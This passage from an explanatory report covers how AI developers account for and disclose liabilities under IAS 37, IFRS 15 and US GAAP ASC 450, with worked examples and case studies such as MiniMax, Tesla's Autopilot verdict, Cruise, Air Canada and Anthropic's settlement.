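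### Measuring the loss for 10,000 customers

A provision is the best estimate of what the company would rationally pay at the year-end to settle the obligation or transfer it to someone else. For a large number of similar claims, the estimate is the average of all the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities, which IAS 37 calls the expected value.

Suppose a fault in a coding agent corrupts the files of 10,000 business customers in November. Their contracts require the developer to pay for restoring the files. The developer estimates from the first few hundred cases that 70 per cent of customers have backups and will claim nothing, 25 per cent will claim $400 each and 5 per cent $6,000 each.

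(0.70 × $0) + (0.25 × $400) + (0.05 × $6,000) = $400 per customer

10,000 × $400 = $4 million

The developer records a provision of $4 million, although any one customer will most likely claim nothing. If it expects to pay within a few months, it can leave the figure undiscounted, because discounting would make hardly any difference.

The method suits this case because each customer's loss depends on that customer's own backups. Suppose instead that the contracts exclude damage to files and the customers all argue that the exclusion is invalid. A single ruling could then decide all 10,000 claims, and the developer would pay either about $4 million or nothing. With a 50 per cent chance of losing, the method would give a provision of $2 million, which matches neither outcome. It would make more sense to treat the claims as one lawsuit and provide for the full $4 million only if the developer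 will probably lose. AI developers are likely to face this problem often, because their customers tend to use the same model and standard contract.

Expected technical progress can reduce a provision only if there is objective evidence for it. The developer may assume that its existing tools will restore files more cheaply as its staff gain experience, but it may not assume that a completely new technology will lower the cost unless it has sufficient objective evidence that the technology will exist in time.

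Suppose the developer's insurance covers everything above the first $1 million. The developer is still liable to its customers for the whole sum, so the provision stays at $4 million. The developer records the $3 million from the insurer as a separate asset only if it is virtually certain to receive the money once it pays the claims. If the insurer has accepted the claim in writing, the income statement can show a net expense of $1 million. If the insurer argues that the policy excludes AI, the expense is $4 million, even if the developer's lawyers think the developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Because a company must record a loss when it is probable but can record the matching recovery only when it is virtually certain, the accounts can show a large loss in one year and a gain in the next from an incident that cost the company little overall.

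### Measuring a single lawsuit

A company facing one lawsuit has no group of claims to average over, so it usually starts from the most likely outcome. It must then raise the figure if the other possible outcomes are mostly higher, or reduce it if they are mostly lower. In the IASB's example, a builder must repair a serious fault in a customer's plant. The repair will most likely work the first time and cost 1,000, but the builder records a larger provision if there is a significant chance that it will have to try again.

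Suppose that a user sues a developer over an injury, and its lawyers put the chance of losing at 70 per cent. If it loses, they see a 60 per cent chance of damages of $10 million, a 30 per cent chance of $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of $40 million. The most likely award is $10 million, but both of the others are higher, so $10 million is too low. The average award if it loses is $16 million:

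(0.60 × $10 million) + (0.30 × $20 million) + (0.10 × $40 million) = $16 million

IAS 37 has no formula for choosing a figure between the two. The developer might defend $13 million by pointing to settlements in similar cases, though another company could reasonably choose $15 million on the same facts.

If the developer expects to pay the $13 million in three years, it must discount the sum, because money due later costs less today. At 4 per cent a year, the provision is about $11.6 million:

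$13 million ÷ 1.04³ ≈ $11.6 million

The provision then grows as the payment date approaches, by about $460,000 in the first year. The developer reports this increase as a borrowing cost.

The lawyers' estimate of the chance of losing matters far more than the discount rate. If they put it at 45 per cent instead of 70, the developer records no provision and describes the case only in its notes, although its expected loss before discounting would still be $7.2 million (45 per cent of $16 million). A modest change in legal opinion can therefore determine whether the whole provision is deducted from profit, and lawyers' estimates for a new kind of injury are unlikely to be precise.

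### Promises to customers

IAS 37 doesn't apply to an AI developer's promise when another standard deals with that kind of obligation. Promises to customers usually fall under IFRS 15, the IASB's standard on revenue.

| Promise | Standard | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| To put right faulty work at no extra charge | IAS 37 | Provision for the likely cost |
| Extra warranty cover that the customer buys separately | IFRS 15 | Revenue spread over the period of cover |
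| Service credits for outages or errors | IFRS 15 | Lower revenue |
| Refunds for dissatisfied customers | IFRS 15 | Lower revenue and a refund liability |
| To indemnify a customer against other people's claims | Usually IAS 37 | Provision if payment is probable |
| A contract that will cost more than it earns | IAS 37 | Provision for the unavoidable loss |

Service credits are probably the most common of these in cloud software. A developer might promise a 10 per cent discount on the month's bill if its service is down for too long. Under IFRS 15 this makes the price variable, as in an IASB example of a contract with a penalty. The developer estimates the credits and deducts them from revenue, so an investor who looked only at provisions would miss this cost of an unreliable model.

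Under an indemnity, the developer agrees to pay if somebody sues its customer over what the model did. IFRS 15 requires companies to account for indemnities against copyright and patent claims under IAS 37, which would normally also apply to a promise to cover claims for injury. By analogy with warranties, a developer with thousands of indemnified customers might have to record a provision before it knew which of them would be sued, as long as it would probably have to pay some of them over work the model had already done. Selling separate cover against the failures of other companies' models would be closer to insurance, which IFRS 17 covers.

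Safety work can also turn a profitable contract into a loss-making one, which accountants call onerous. Suppose a developer has agreed to run a bank's customer service for a fixed price, with $10 million still to be paid by the bank. After an incident, the developer has to add human reviewers, which raises the remaining direct costs to $14 million. It could finish the work and lose $4 million, or cancel and pay a $3 million penalty. It first writes down any assets used for the contract that have lost value, then records a provision for the smaller loss, $3 million. This is a rare case in which a company records the cost of future safety work in advance, and it does so only because it has already committed to the price.

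### The proposed changes to IAS 37

In November 2024 the IASB proposed changing the test for a present obligation, the costs that a provision includes, and the discount rate. The new test would replace the concept of an obligating event with three conditions. The company would have to have a responsibility that it has no practical ability to avoid, the responsibility would have to be to transfer something of value without getting fair value back, and the company would have to have already taken the action that triggers it.

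In the first draft, a company had a legal obligation only if ignoring it would cost significantly more than meeting it. Critics objected that this defined legal obligations too narrowly. In December 2025 the IASB tentatively decided that the other party's ability to go to court is enough for a legal obligation. According to the IASB's *Project update* (2026), a company would weigh the consequences only where the other party has some different power, such as restricting the company's access to economic benefits. This could apply to a regulator that can't fine an AI developer but can shut it out of a national market.

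The draft kept the test of valid expectations for constructive obligations. Some respondents wanted to require a company to consider what breaking its promise would cost it. The IASB's staff recommended against adding this requirement, partly because it would need new research and could delay the project. They also advised against listing factors for judging climate promises, because companies might rely too heavily on the list. AI developers with safety policies would thus still have to make the difficult judgment of whether those policies have created valid expectations.

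If the developer's own engineers restored the 10,000 customers' files, the proposal on costs would require the provision to include a share of their salaries as well as any extra spending. The board has tentatively limited the proposal to obligations to provide goods or services, so that it doesn't change how companies treat legal fees when they settle a claim in cash.

The discount rate could matter more to AI developers that are losing money. Some companies now use a rate that includes the risk of defaulting on their own debts, although the most common practice is to leave this out. In the lawsuit above, a developer that used 10 per cent instead of 4 would report about $9.8 million instead of $11.6 million, so its liability would look smaller because its finances were weaker. The IASB proposes to require companies to use a risk-free rate and disclose it. *Plan for completing redeliberations*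 (2026) reports wide support for this. The few opponents were mainly Canadian oil and gas companies, which feared a disadvantage against American rivals that use a higher rate.

None of this is in force, so companies preparing accounts for December 2026 use the existing standard. The IASB's *Work Plan―Update* (2026) said in June that a decision on the project's direction should come within about six months. On 18 November all 13 board members agreed to go ahead with detailed rules for levies and to keep the proposed transition rules (IASB, 2026). They also discussed the revised examples but made no decisions on them. After finishing the technical work, the board still has to assess the likely effects and decide whether to consult again.

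The IASB's proposed changes would probably not make a company record a provision for an injury any earlier. In the revised warranty example, the past event is the sale of *defective* products instead of the sale of products under warranty, but the company still records the provision at the time of sale. If a model gives harmful advice in December and the user falls ill in January, the argument for a provision at 31 December is weak where the law makes the developer pay for causing harm, because it hasn't caused any by then. That argument relies on the draft's description of the past event as an action after which the company "will or may" have to pay.

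A levy on AI developers is more likely to produce an earlier provision. Suppose a government charges 2 per cent of a developer's yearly revenue above $500 million to pay for safety testing. The developer earns $400 million by 30 June and expects $1 billion for the year, so it expects to owe $10 million. Under current rules it records nothing in its half-year accounts, because its revenue hasn't reached the threshold. Under the IASB's draft it would record 40 per cent of the bill, or $4 million. As of June 2026 the board had not yet reconsidered this part of the draft, though its staff expected no major problems.

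## What must a company disclose when it records no provision?

If a claim doesn't meet the conditions for a provision, the developer may still have to disclose it in the notes to its accounts, often with an estimate of the cost.

### What counts as a contingent liability

The chatbot lawsuit was a contingent liability at first because the developer disputed that it owed anything and expected to win.

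In other cases the obligation is clear but the company probably won't have to pay. For example, a developer might promise one customer that it will pay to restore any data its agent destroys. The agent destroys some files, but the customer has a full backup and doesn't intend to claim. The developer also has a contingent liability in this case.

A company can also have a contingent liability when it shares an obligation with others. Suppose a court holds a developer and a hospital chain jointly liable for $10 million, so the injured patient can collect the whole sum from either. The developer expects the chain to pay $4 million. Under IAS 37, the developer records a provision for its own $6 million and treats the other $4 million as a contingent liability, because it would have to pay that too if the chain couldn't. This could come up fairly often, since many people use AI models through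 products that other companies sell.

### What the note has to contain

The company must briefly describe each class of contingent liability and, where practicable, give the likely cost, the uncertainties and any prospect of reimbursement. It estimates the cost by the same methods as for a provision. If it can't practicably provide some of this information, it has to say so.

A company may group claims into one class only if a single description fits them all. The IASB allows a company to combine warranties on different products, but not ordinary warranties with amounts subject to legal proceedings. A developer could reasonably group forty similar copyright claims, but would struggle to defend adding a lawsuit over a user's death.

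If one incident leads to both a provision and a contingent liability, the company must show the connection. Suppose a faulty agent breaks into 40 companies' networks, and the developer accepts that it owes money to 30 of them but disputes the claims of the other 10. If the developer didn't link the provision for the 30 claims to the contingent liability for the other 10, an investor might think they came from two separate, smaller incidents.

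Notes on contingent liabilities are less detailed than notes on provisions. For each class of provision, a company must show the opening and closing balances and the amounts it added, spent and reversed. IAS 37 does not require this reconciliation for contingent liabilities, so a claim can disappear from the notes from one year to the next without explanation.

### When a company may leave information out

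A company doesn't have to disclose a contingent liability if the chance of paying is remote. IAS 37 doesn't define "remote" as a percentage, though accountants often think of it as about 5 or 10 per cent. The test covers any payment, including a settlement. A developer that is almost certain to win at trial still can't call the chance of paying remote if it would probably pay the claimant $1 million to drop the case.

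Paragraph 92 of IAS 37 has a narrower exemption for information that could seriously prejudice the company's position in a dispute. Suppose a developer's lawyers expect to settle a claim for $40 million. If the developer published that figure, the claimant would be unlikely to accept less. The developer may withhold the figure, but it must still disclose the general nature of the dispute and say that it has withheld information, and why. The exemption also covers provisions, where a published balance could reveal even more about what the company expects to pay. The Austrian steelmaker voestalpine has used it to withhold details of its provisions for cartel proceedings.

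The IASB expects companies to need the exemption in paragraph 92 only in "extremely rare cases". It applies when disclosure would harm the company's position in a dispute with other parties about the same matter, so fear of bad publicity or of losing customers isn't enough. An AI developer might worry that describing a flaw in its model would help attackers exploit it. That concern alone wouldn't qualify for the exemption, but the developer probably wouldn't need it, because a brief description of a lawsuit doesn't have to include the technical details.

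### One lawsuit under IFRS and US GAAP

ASC 450, the part of US GAAP that covers possible losses, sorts them into three bands. A loss is "probable" if it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between. A company must record a loss if it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If it is at least reasonably possible that the company will lose money, or lose more than it has already recorded, it must describe the matter in the notes to its financial statements and either estimate the loss or range of loss or state that it can't.

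Suppose a developer faces one lawsuit. If it loses, it will pay between $100 million and $300 million, with every amount in that range equally likely. Its lawyers put the chance of losing at 60 per cent.

Under IFRS, a loss at 60 per cent is more likely than not, so the developer records a provision. It uses the midpoint of the range:

($100 million + $300 million) ÷ 2 = $200 million

Under US GAAP, the developer would probably record nothing. ASC 450 doesn't set a percentage for "probable", but accountants commonly look for a likelihood of 70 or 80 per cent. The developer would describe the case in its notes and give the range of $100 million to $300 million.

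Suppose a bad ruling raises the chance of losing to 80 per cent. The IFRS provision stays at $200 million, because in a single case like this the chance of losing determines whether the developer records a provision but not how large it is. Under US GAAP the loss is now probable, and a company records the lowest amount in a range when no other amount is a better estimate. The developer therefore records $100 million and discloses that it could lose up to $200 million more.

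| Chance of losing | Recorded under IFRS | Recorded under US GAAP | Possible further loss in the US notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million to $300 million |
| 60% | $200 million | Probably nothing | $100 million to $300 million |
| 80% | $200 million | $100 million | Up to $200 million |

Neither set of rules produces the expected loss, which is $120 million at 60 per cent and $160 million at 80 per cent.

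The difference between the two sets of accounts disappears once the case ends, but investors learn of the cost at different times. If the court awards $250 million, the IFRS developer has already charged $200 million against profit and charges the other $50 million now. The American developer, having recorded $100 million, now has to charge $150 million. (These figures ignore discounting, which would reduce the IFRS provision if payment were years away. American companies seldom discount lawsuits, because they need to know the amount and timing of the payments reliably first.)

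A settlement offer can narrow the gap. In practice, if the American developer offers the claimant $150 million, it would normally treat that as the new minimum and record at least that much.

ASC 450 has no equivalent of the exemption in paragraph 92 of IAS 37. American companies protect themselves in other ways, such as giving one combined range for many cases or stating that they can't estimate the loss. The FASB proposed more detailed disclosures about lawsuits in 2008 and again in 2010, but dropped the project in 2012 after companies and their lawyers objected that the information would help plaintiffs.

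The rules also differ for claims that nobody has made yet. Suppose a developer finds in its logs that its chatbot has injured a user. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user will sue, and a 30 per cent chance that the user will win if so. The chance of having to pay is 18 per cent:

0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

That is too high to be remote, so under IFRS the developer would disclose a contingent liability if it was material. Under US GAAP, if the user has shown no awareness of having a claim, the developer first asks whether a lawsuit is probable. At 60 per cent, it may well decide that a lawsuit is not probable and leave the injury out of its notes.

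### How the note on uncertain assumptions fits in

If the developer reports under IFRS and has recorded the $200 million, it may also have to include the lawsuit in its note on uncertain assumptions. (The requirement moves from paragraph 125 of IAS 1 to paragraph 31A of IAS 8 when a company adopts IFRS 18.)

That note covers only amounts that could change materially within a year, but the IASB's November 2025 examples suggest that a developer can't leave a case out just because the trial is three years away. In the manufacturer's plant example, uncertainty about climate regulation could last for many years, but the company still has to disclose its assumptions because it might revise them within a year. Similarly, an appeal court's ruling against another AI company could raise the developer's estimate to $280 million long before its own trial.

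Another of the examples concerns a petrochemical company that must eventually dismantle its plants and restore the sites. Its provision is small because the work is far in the future and the cost is discounted to present value. The company still describes the obligation and its assumptions, because climate policy could force it to close the plants early. An AI developer may likewise need to explain a small provision if a change in one assumption could make it very large.

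If the lawyers instead put the chance of losing at 45 per cent, the developer records no provision, so the note on assumptions has no recorded amount to explain. But a separate rule, now in paragraph 27G of IAS 8, requires companies to disclose the judgments that most affect the figures in their accounts. Deciding that a $200 million claim falls just below the threshold could easily be one of them. The developer might then have to explain that decision as well as describe the lawsuit.

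### MiniMax and the Hollywood studios

In September 2025 Disney, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer that reports under IFRS, alleging large-scale piracy (Axios, *Disney, NBCU, WBD sue Chinese AI firm MiniMax*, 2025). They say its image and video service, Hailuo AI, gives users pictures and videos of characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Shrek. The dispute is about copyright, not AI safety, but the same accounting rules would apply if users had sued over injuries.

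MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* contains two statements that seem to conflict. On page 11, in management's discussion of the year, MiniMax states that "the Company had no material contingent liabilities" at 31 December 2025. On page 156, in the notes to the accounts, it discloses that "certain subsidiaries" are defending several intellectual property cases. The directors say they have made no provision because they can't predict the likelihood of winning or the damages. They don't name a plaintiff or give an amount.

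MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) repeats both statements. The only real change is that the cases, which were "still at an early stage" in the annual report, now "remain ongoing".

The annual report defines "the Company" as the parent, a Cayman Islands company, and "the Group" as the parent and its subsidiaries together. This offers the simplest way to reconcile the statements, since the parent might have no contingent liabilities of its own while its subsidiaries face several lawsuits. But management doesn't always follow the definitions in its discussion. On the same page it gives "the Company's" ratio of liabilities to assets as 343.3 per cent, which is the group's ratio. The parent's own ratio, calculated from its balance sheet in the notes, is about 216 per cent.

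Management may instead have meant that the lawsuits exist but aren't material. Whether that is plausible depends heavily on the benchmark. The studios want up to $150,000 for each work infringed, according to PPC Land's *major studios file copyright lawsuit against chinese ai company*. MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was $79.0 million, and 1 per cent of that is $790,000, so damages for just six works at the top rate would be material:

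6 × $150,000 = $900,000

The answer is very different if the benchmark is MiniMax's pre-tax loss of $1.87 billion. Five per cent of that loss is about $94 million, and reaching that amount would take more than 620 works at the top rate. But $1.59 billion of the loss came from a rise in the value of preferred shares and similar instruments, which MiniMax had to count as liabilities before it listed in January 2026. That rise was not a cost of running the business, so revenue is probably the better benchmark.

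zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology news site TMTPost, suggested that damages could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. At the top rate, $100 million would require about 670 infringed works. MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of its draft prospectus, assumed that the company would use about $27.9 million of cash a month, so a $100 million award would cost it more than three and a half months of spending. Investors would probably want to know about a loss of that size, even though MiniMax had cash and short-term investments of about $1.05 billion at the end of 2025.

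Someone may also have reused a standard sentence without checking it against the notes. That would be careless, but it wouldn't by itself mean the accounts broke IAS 37, because the standard governs the notes and the company disclosed the lawsuits there.

MiniMax's auditor, Ernst & Young, gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion, which covers the note on page 156 but not management's discussion. Ernst & Young had to read the discussion and report any material inconsistency with the accounts, and it had "nothing to report". It singled out only research and development spending as especially significant to the audit. It reviewed the half-year figures but did not audit them, and a review involves much less checking.

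### Does MiniMax's note meet the standard?

IAS 37 requires only a brief description, so MiniMax didn't have to name the studios. It could also group similar cases together. The directors gave no estimate, and they could fairly argue that none was practicable. US copyright law normally lets a court award from $750 to $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was willful. For 500 works, the range is $375,000 to $75 million. The directors didn't use the words "not practicable", but they said they couldn't predict the damages, which means much the same thing.

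The directors' reason for making no provision is harder to assess. Directors have to judge which outcome is more likely, and they can't omit a provision just because they are unable to predict the outcome. MiniMax's directors may have meant only that the evidence didn't show the company would probably lose, which is a reasonable view of cases at an early stage. If they thought it probably would lose but couldn't estimate the damages, they would have needed to show that this was one of the "extremely rare" cases in which no reliable estimate is possible. The wording of the note is consistent with either view. It would be better suited to US GAAP, which expressly allows a company to state that it can't estimate a reasonably possible loss.

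The note on uncertain assumptions doesn't mention the lawsuits either. It covers only the valuation of MiniMax's preferred shares and share options. Omitting the lawsuits is consistent with the rules, because MiniMax had recorded no liability for them.

MiniMax didn't invoke the exemption in paragraph 92, and it would have had difficulty using it to withhold the basic facts. The studios' complaint is public, so repeating their demands in MiniMax's accounts could hardly have given them an advantage. MiniMax could have told investors who was suing, which product the case concerned and how much the studios wanted per work, without revealing what its lawyers thought of the claim.

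The lawsuit could have been dismissed on a procedural point. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. ordered the studios to show that they had formally delivered the complaint to MiniMax or had a good reason for missing the usual 90-day deadline. The studios replied on 24 December that the deadline doesn't apply to defendants in China and Singapore, and that delivery there could take eight to 24 months (Levy, 2025, *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*).

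The judge had threatened to dismiss the case "without prejudice", which would have left the studios free to sue again, so a dismissal would not necessarily have made the risk remote. Slow delivery of the complaint mainly delays any payment. It does not affect whether MiniMax owes anything, since any obligation would come from the alleged copying.

When MiniMax published its half-year results on 26 August 2026, it still described its intellectual property cases as unresolved but did not name the studios. Its directors will have to judge the cases again for the accounts to 31 December 2026. If they then think MiniMax will probably lose, they will need a much stronger reason for recording no provision than the difficulty of predicting damages.

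## Which AI failures have already shown up in company accounts?

MiniMax has recorded no expense for the Hollywood lawsuits, but other companies have already had to quantify losses from AI or from harmful software. In the AI cases, companies have mostly recorded losses on their own property and projects, and much smaller amounts owed to the people their systems hurt. The largest liabilities, at Anthropic and Volkswagen, did not come from AI safety failures.

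### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, used to buy, repair and sell homes through its Zillow Offers business. A pricing model helped it forecast what each home would sell for a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes but sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), and it had paid more than it now expected to get back.

Zillow Group wrote down its inventory of homes held for sale by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home it bought in the quarter. The charge went into cost of revenue, so it reduced gross profit. It equalled just under 4 per cent of the company's 2021 revenue of $8.1 billion and 58 per cent of its $528 million net loss, based on the annual figures in National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results* (2022).

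Under both IFRS and US GAAP, a company must write down its goods as soon as it expects to sell them for less than they cost, even without an injured person, a lawsuit or a legal duty. Zillow therefore recorded its loss in the same quarter as it made the bad purchases, whereas a developer whose model injures a customer might record nothing for years.

Zillow also warned of another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not bought yet and so could not write down. Under IFRS, it would have had to check whether any contracts it had already signed for those homes were onerous, which could have brought some of the loss forward. The inventory losses turned out smaller than it expected, but Zillow Group reported that the homes business lost $650 million over the year, before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items.

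It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". But Zillow's managers used those forecasts to decide how many homes to buy, and the company lacked the capacity to resell them quickly. It closed the business and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

### Cruise's robotaxi

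On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too, then dragged her as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country. Smart Cities Dive reported that Cruise also lost key executives and laid off nearly a quarter of its workers.

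Cruise lost $2.7 billion before tax in 2023, plus about $500 million in restructuring costs, according to *GM to Cut Cruise Self-Driving Car Spending by $1 Billion* (Hope, 2024). The accident accounts for only part of this $3.2 billion, since Cruise employed many engineers, had few paying passengers, and had already lost about $1.9 billion in 2022. The restructuring costs are a better guide to what the accident cost. They were about 0.3 per cent of GM's $172 billion revenue but nearly 5 per cent of its pre-tax profit of about $10.4 billion, which is close to the usual materiality threshold for a profitable company.

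The injury itself cost far less, with Cruise reportedly paying the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise also faced a $1.5 million fine over an alleged cover-up, according to a December 2023 report on Fortune's *General Motors* news page. The lost permits probably had little or no value on GM's balance sheet, because companies don't usually record an asset for a permit they obtain by passing tests. But losing them cost GM money through idle cars, redundancy pay and canceled plans.

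GM cut its spending on Cruise by $1 billion for 2024, although its chief executive, Mary Barra, insisted that the underlying technology was sound. In December 2024 it stopped funding robotaxis. Barra cited the time and expense of expanding the business and the growing competition, but not the accident (Fortune, 2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The accident probably contributed to the decision, since it kept Cruise's driverless taxis off the road while rivals expanded, but readers can't tell from GM's accounts how much.

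### Tesla's Autopilot verdict

In April 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida bent down to pick up his phone while the car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. On 1 August 2025 a jury awarded $129 million in compensation and found Tesla 33 per cent at fault. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, against Tesla alone. Tesla's total is about $243 million:

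(0.33 × $129 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

In its first quarterly accounts after the verdict, Tesla (2025) stated that it had recorded "an immaterial accrual" but didn't give the figure. "Accrual" is the American term for a liability recorded before it is paid. The full award would have been 0.9 per cent of the quarter's revenue of $28.1 billion, but nearly 18 per cent of its net income of $1.37 billion.

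In the same quarter, Tesla recorded a $238 million charge for reorganizing its AI chip design and gave it a separate note. The charge is almost exactly the size of the verdict, so Tesla evidently considered an expense of that size large enough to show separately. The accrual is presumably much smaller.

Tesla may well have followed the rules. It argues that the facts and the law don't justify the damages. If it thinks an appeal court could throw out most of the award, the range of possible losses starts near zero, and US GAAP may let it record that lowest amount. Under IFRS, if Tesla expected to lose, it would start from the most likely outcome instead.

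The difference could be large. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $43 million in compensation and $128 million in punitive damages. If that were the most likely outcome, an IFRS provision might be around $170 million.

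The trial judge rejected Tesla's request to overturn or reduce the award on 19 February 2026, and Tesla filed its appeal on 16 March. On 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. So did a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla had lost again in court, but its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 described the accrual in the same words as before, so investors can't tell whether the amount has changed (Tesla, 2026). The award was equal to half of that quarter's net income, which had fallen to $477 million.

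Tesla faces claims over Autopilot from crash victims. It also faces proposed class actions from customers who bought its driver-assistance features and from shareholders who allege that it exaggerated how well its self-driving systems worked. Tesla has told investors that it can't estimate the possible losses from these class actions. A single weakness in a model can therefore lead to separate claims from customers, shareholders and the people it hurts.

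### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada, which reports under IFRS, refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

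Air Canada's revenue in 2024 was about C$22.3 billion, so the award to Moffatt equalled slightly more than one second of sales. Even if the chatbot had misled 10,000 other passengers, and the airline owed each of them the C$650 that Moffatt received in damages, the total would be only C$6.5 million, or 0.03 per cent of revenue. Because the money would be a partial refund of fares, the airline might well record it as a reduction in revenue instead of a provision.

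The Air Canada ruling mattered to other companies because it showed they could be liable for what their chatbots tell customers. But the award was far too small to find in Air Canada's accounts, so an investor would have learned about it from the news.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* class action. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that the company had complained in a court filing of "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial that could have cost it as much as $1 trillion. Before the settlement, the possible loss ranged from very little to many times what the company was worth. Once the company had agreed to an amount, the loss was probable and easy to estimate, so US GAAP required the company to record it.

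Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reported that a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had to record the liability before that approval, even though the court could still have rejected the settlement.

How large the settlement looks depends heavily on the benchmark. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported Anthropic's 2025 results from Reuters' account of the draft prospectus.

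| Anthropic's 2025 figures | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Nearly $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Operating expenses | $12.65 billion | 12% |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | 19% |
| Net loss | $42 billion | 4% |

As with MiniMax, the net loss is a poor benchmark because about $34 billion of it came from a rise in the estimated value of financing that could convert into Anthropic shares. Five per cent of the net loss would be $2.1 billion, more than the settlement.

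The company has also grown so fast that the settlement soon became much smaller relative to its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in the settlement's $1.5 billion in about eight days.

Insurance did not cover the whole settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Under US GAAP, a company can generally record an insurance recovery once it is probable, up to the amount of the loss it has recorded, whereas IFRS requires the recovery to be virtually certain. If an insurer disputed part of such a claim, a developer reporting under IFRS could therefore show a larger loss at first than a competitor reporting under US GAAP with the same policy.

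### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen, a German carmaker that reports under IFRS, had a much larger loss from harmful software, though the software was not AI and did not malfunction. Volkswagen deliberately fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. American regulators made this public in September 2015.

The company charged €6.7 billion against its third-quarter profit, mainly for repairing the cars. By its 2015 annual report, the charge for the year had grown to €16.2 billion, including about €7 billion for legal risks. The full charge was 7.6 per cent of its €213 billion revenue. Together with some smaller items, it turned an operating profit of €12.8 billion into an operating loss of €4.1 billion. Further charges in later years took the total above €30 billion.

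The Volkswagen case fits the conditions in IAS 37 unusually well. The company had already sold the cars, the software was unlawful, and it had no realistic way to avoid repairing the cars or buying them back. It also knew how many cars were affected, so it could estimate the cost of repairs. Its estimates of what courts and regulators would demand were much less accurate. A developer facing a new kind of AI claim would probably have the same trouble, so investors should treat its first provision with caution.

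An AI developer might record a smaller provision than Volkswagen did, because it can often correct a model for every user at once on its own servers, and it usually can't record the cost of that work in advance. But if the faulty model ran inside customers' robots or cars, the developer could face a recall much like Volkswagen's.

### What a fall in the share price proves

Some AI failures hardly affect the accounts but greatly affect the share price. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8 per cent in a day, which took about $100 billion off its market value. Nobody had a claim against Alphabet over the mistake, so Alphabet had no liability to record.

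Researchers measure such reactions with event studies. They use past trading to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the predicted change from the actual one around the day of the news. If a company's shares usually match the market but fall 3 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 4 per cent. Averaging over many events reduces the effect of unrelated news.

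Researchers have studied data breaches in this way for much longer than AI incidents. Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, examined 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001 and found that the companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value, or about $1.65 billion each, within two days. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Lei Zhou (2011), in *The Impact of Information Security Breaches*, found a much weaker effect for breaches after September 2001. Investors may also react less to AI incidents as they get used to them, so an average from the first few years could be a poor guide to later years.

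AI incidents are also harder to study. Until 2026 few leading developers had their own listed shares, and a chatbot's failure matters little to a company as large as Alphabet or Microsoft. Many incidents come to light gradually, so there is no single day on which to measure the market's reaction.

The SEC's staff tell managers to consider the market reaction they expect. A sharp fall in the share price is good evidence that investors cared about the news, but it doesn't show which piece of news they cared about. Zillow's shares fell by about 25 per cent the day after it announced the write-down, but it had also announced that it was closing its home-buying business, cutting a quarter of its staff and expecting further losses. Alphabet's fall came a day after Microsoft demonstrated a rival search engine, so investors may have worried more about competition than about one wrong answer.

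The lack of a fall in the share price is even weaker evidence of whether a loss is material. Suppose that investors value a developer at $500 billion and its shares typically move by 2 per cent a day. A $5 billion loss would reduce its value by 1 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary trading. Yet if the developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, the loss equals half a year's revenue and is plainly material. Managers also have to judge materiality when they prepare the accounts, before they can see how the market reacts.

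### Who received the money

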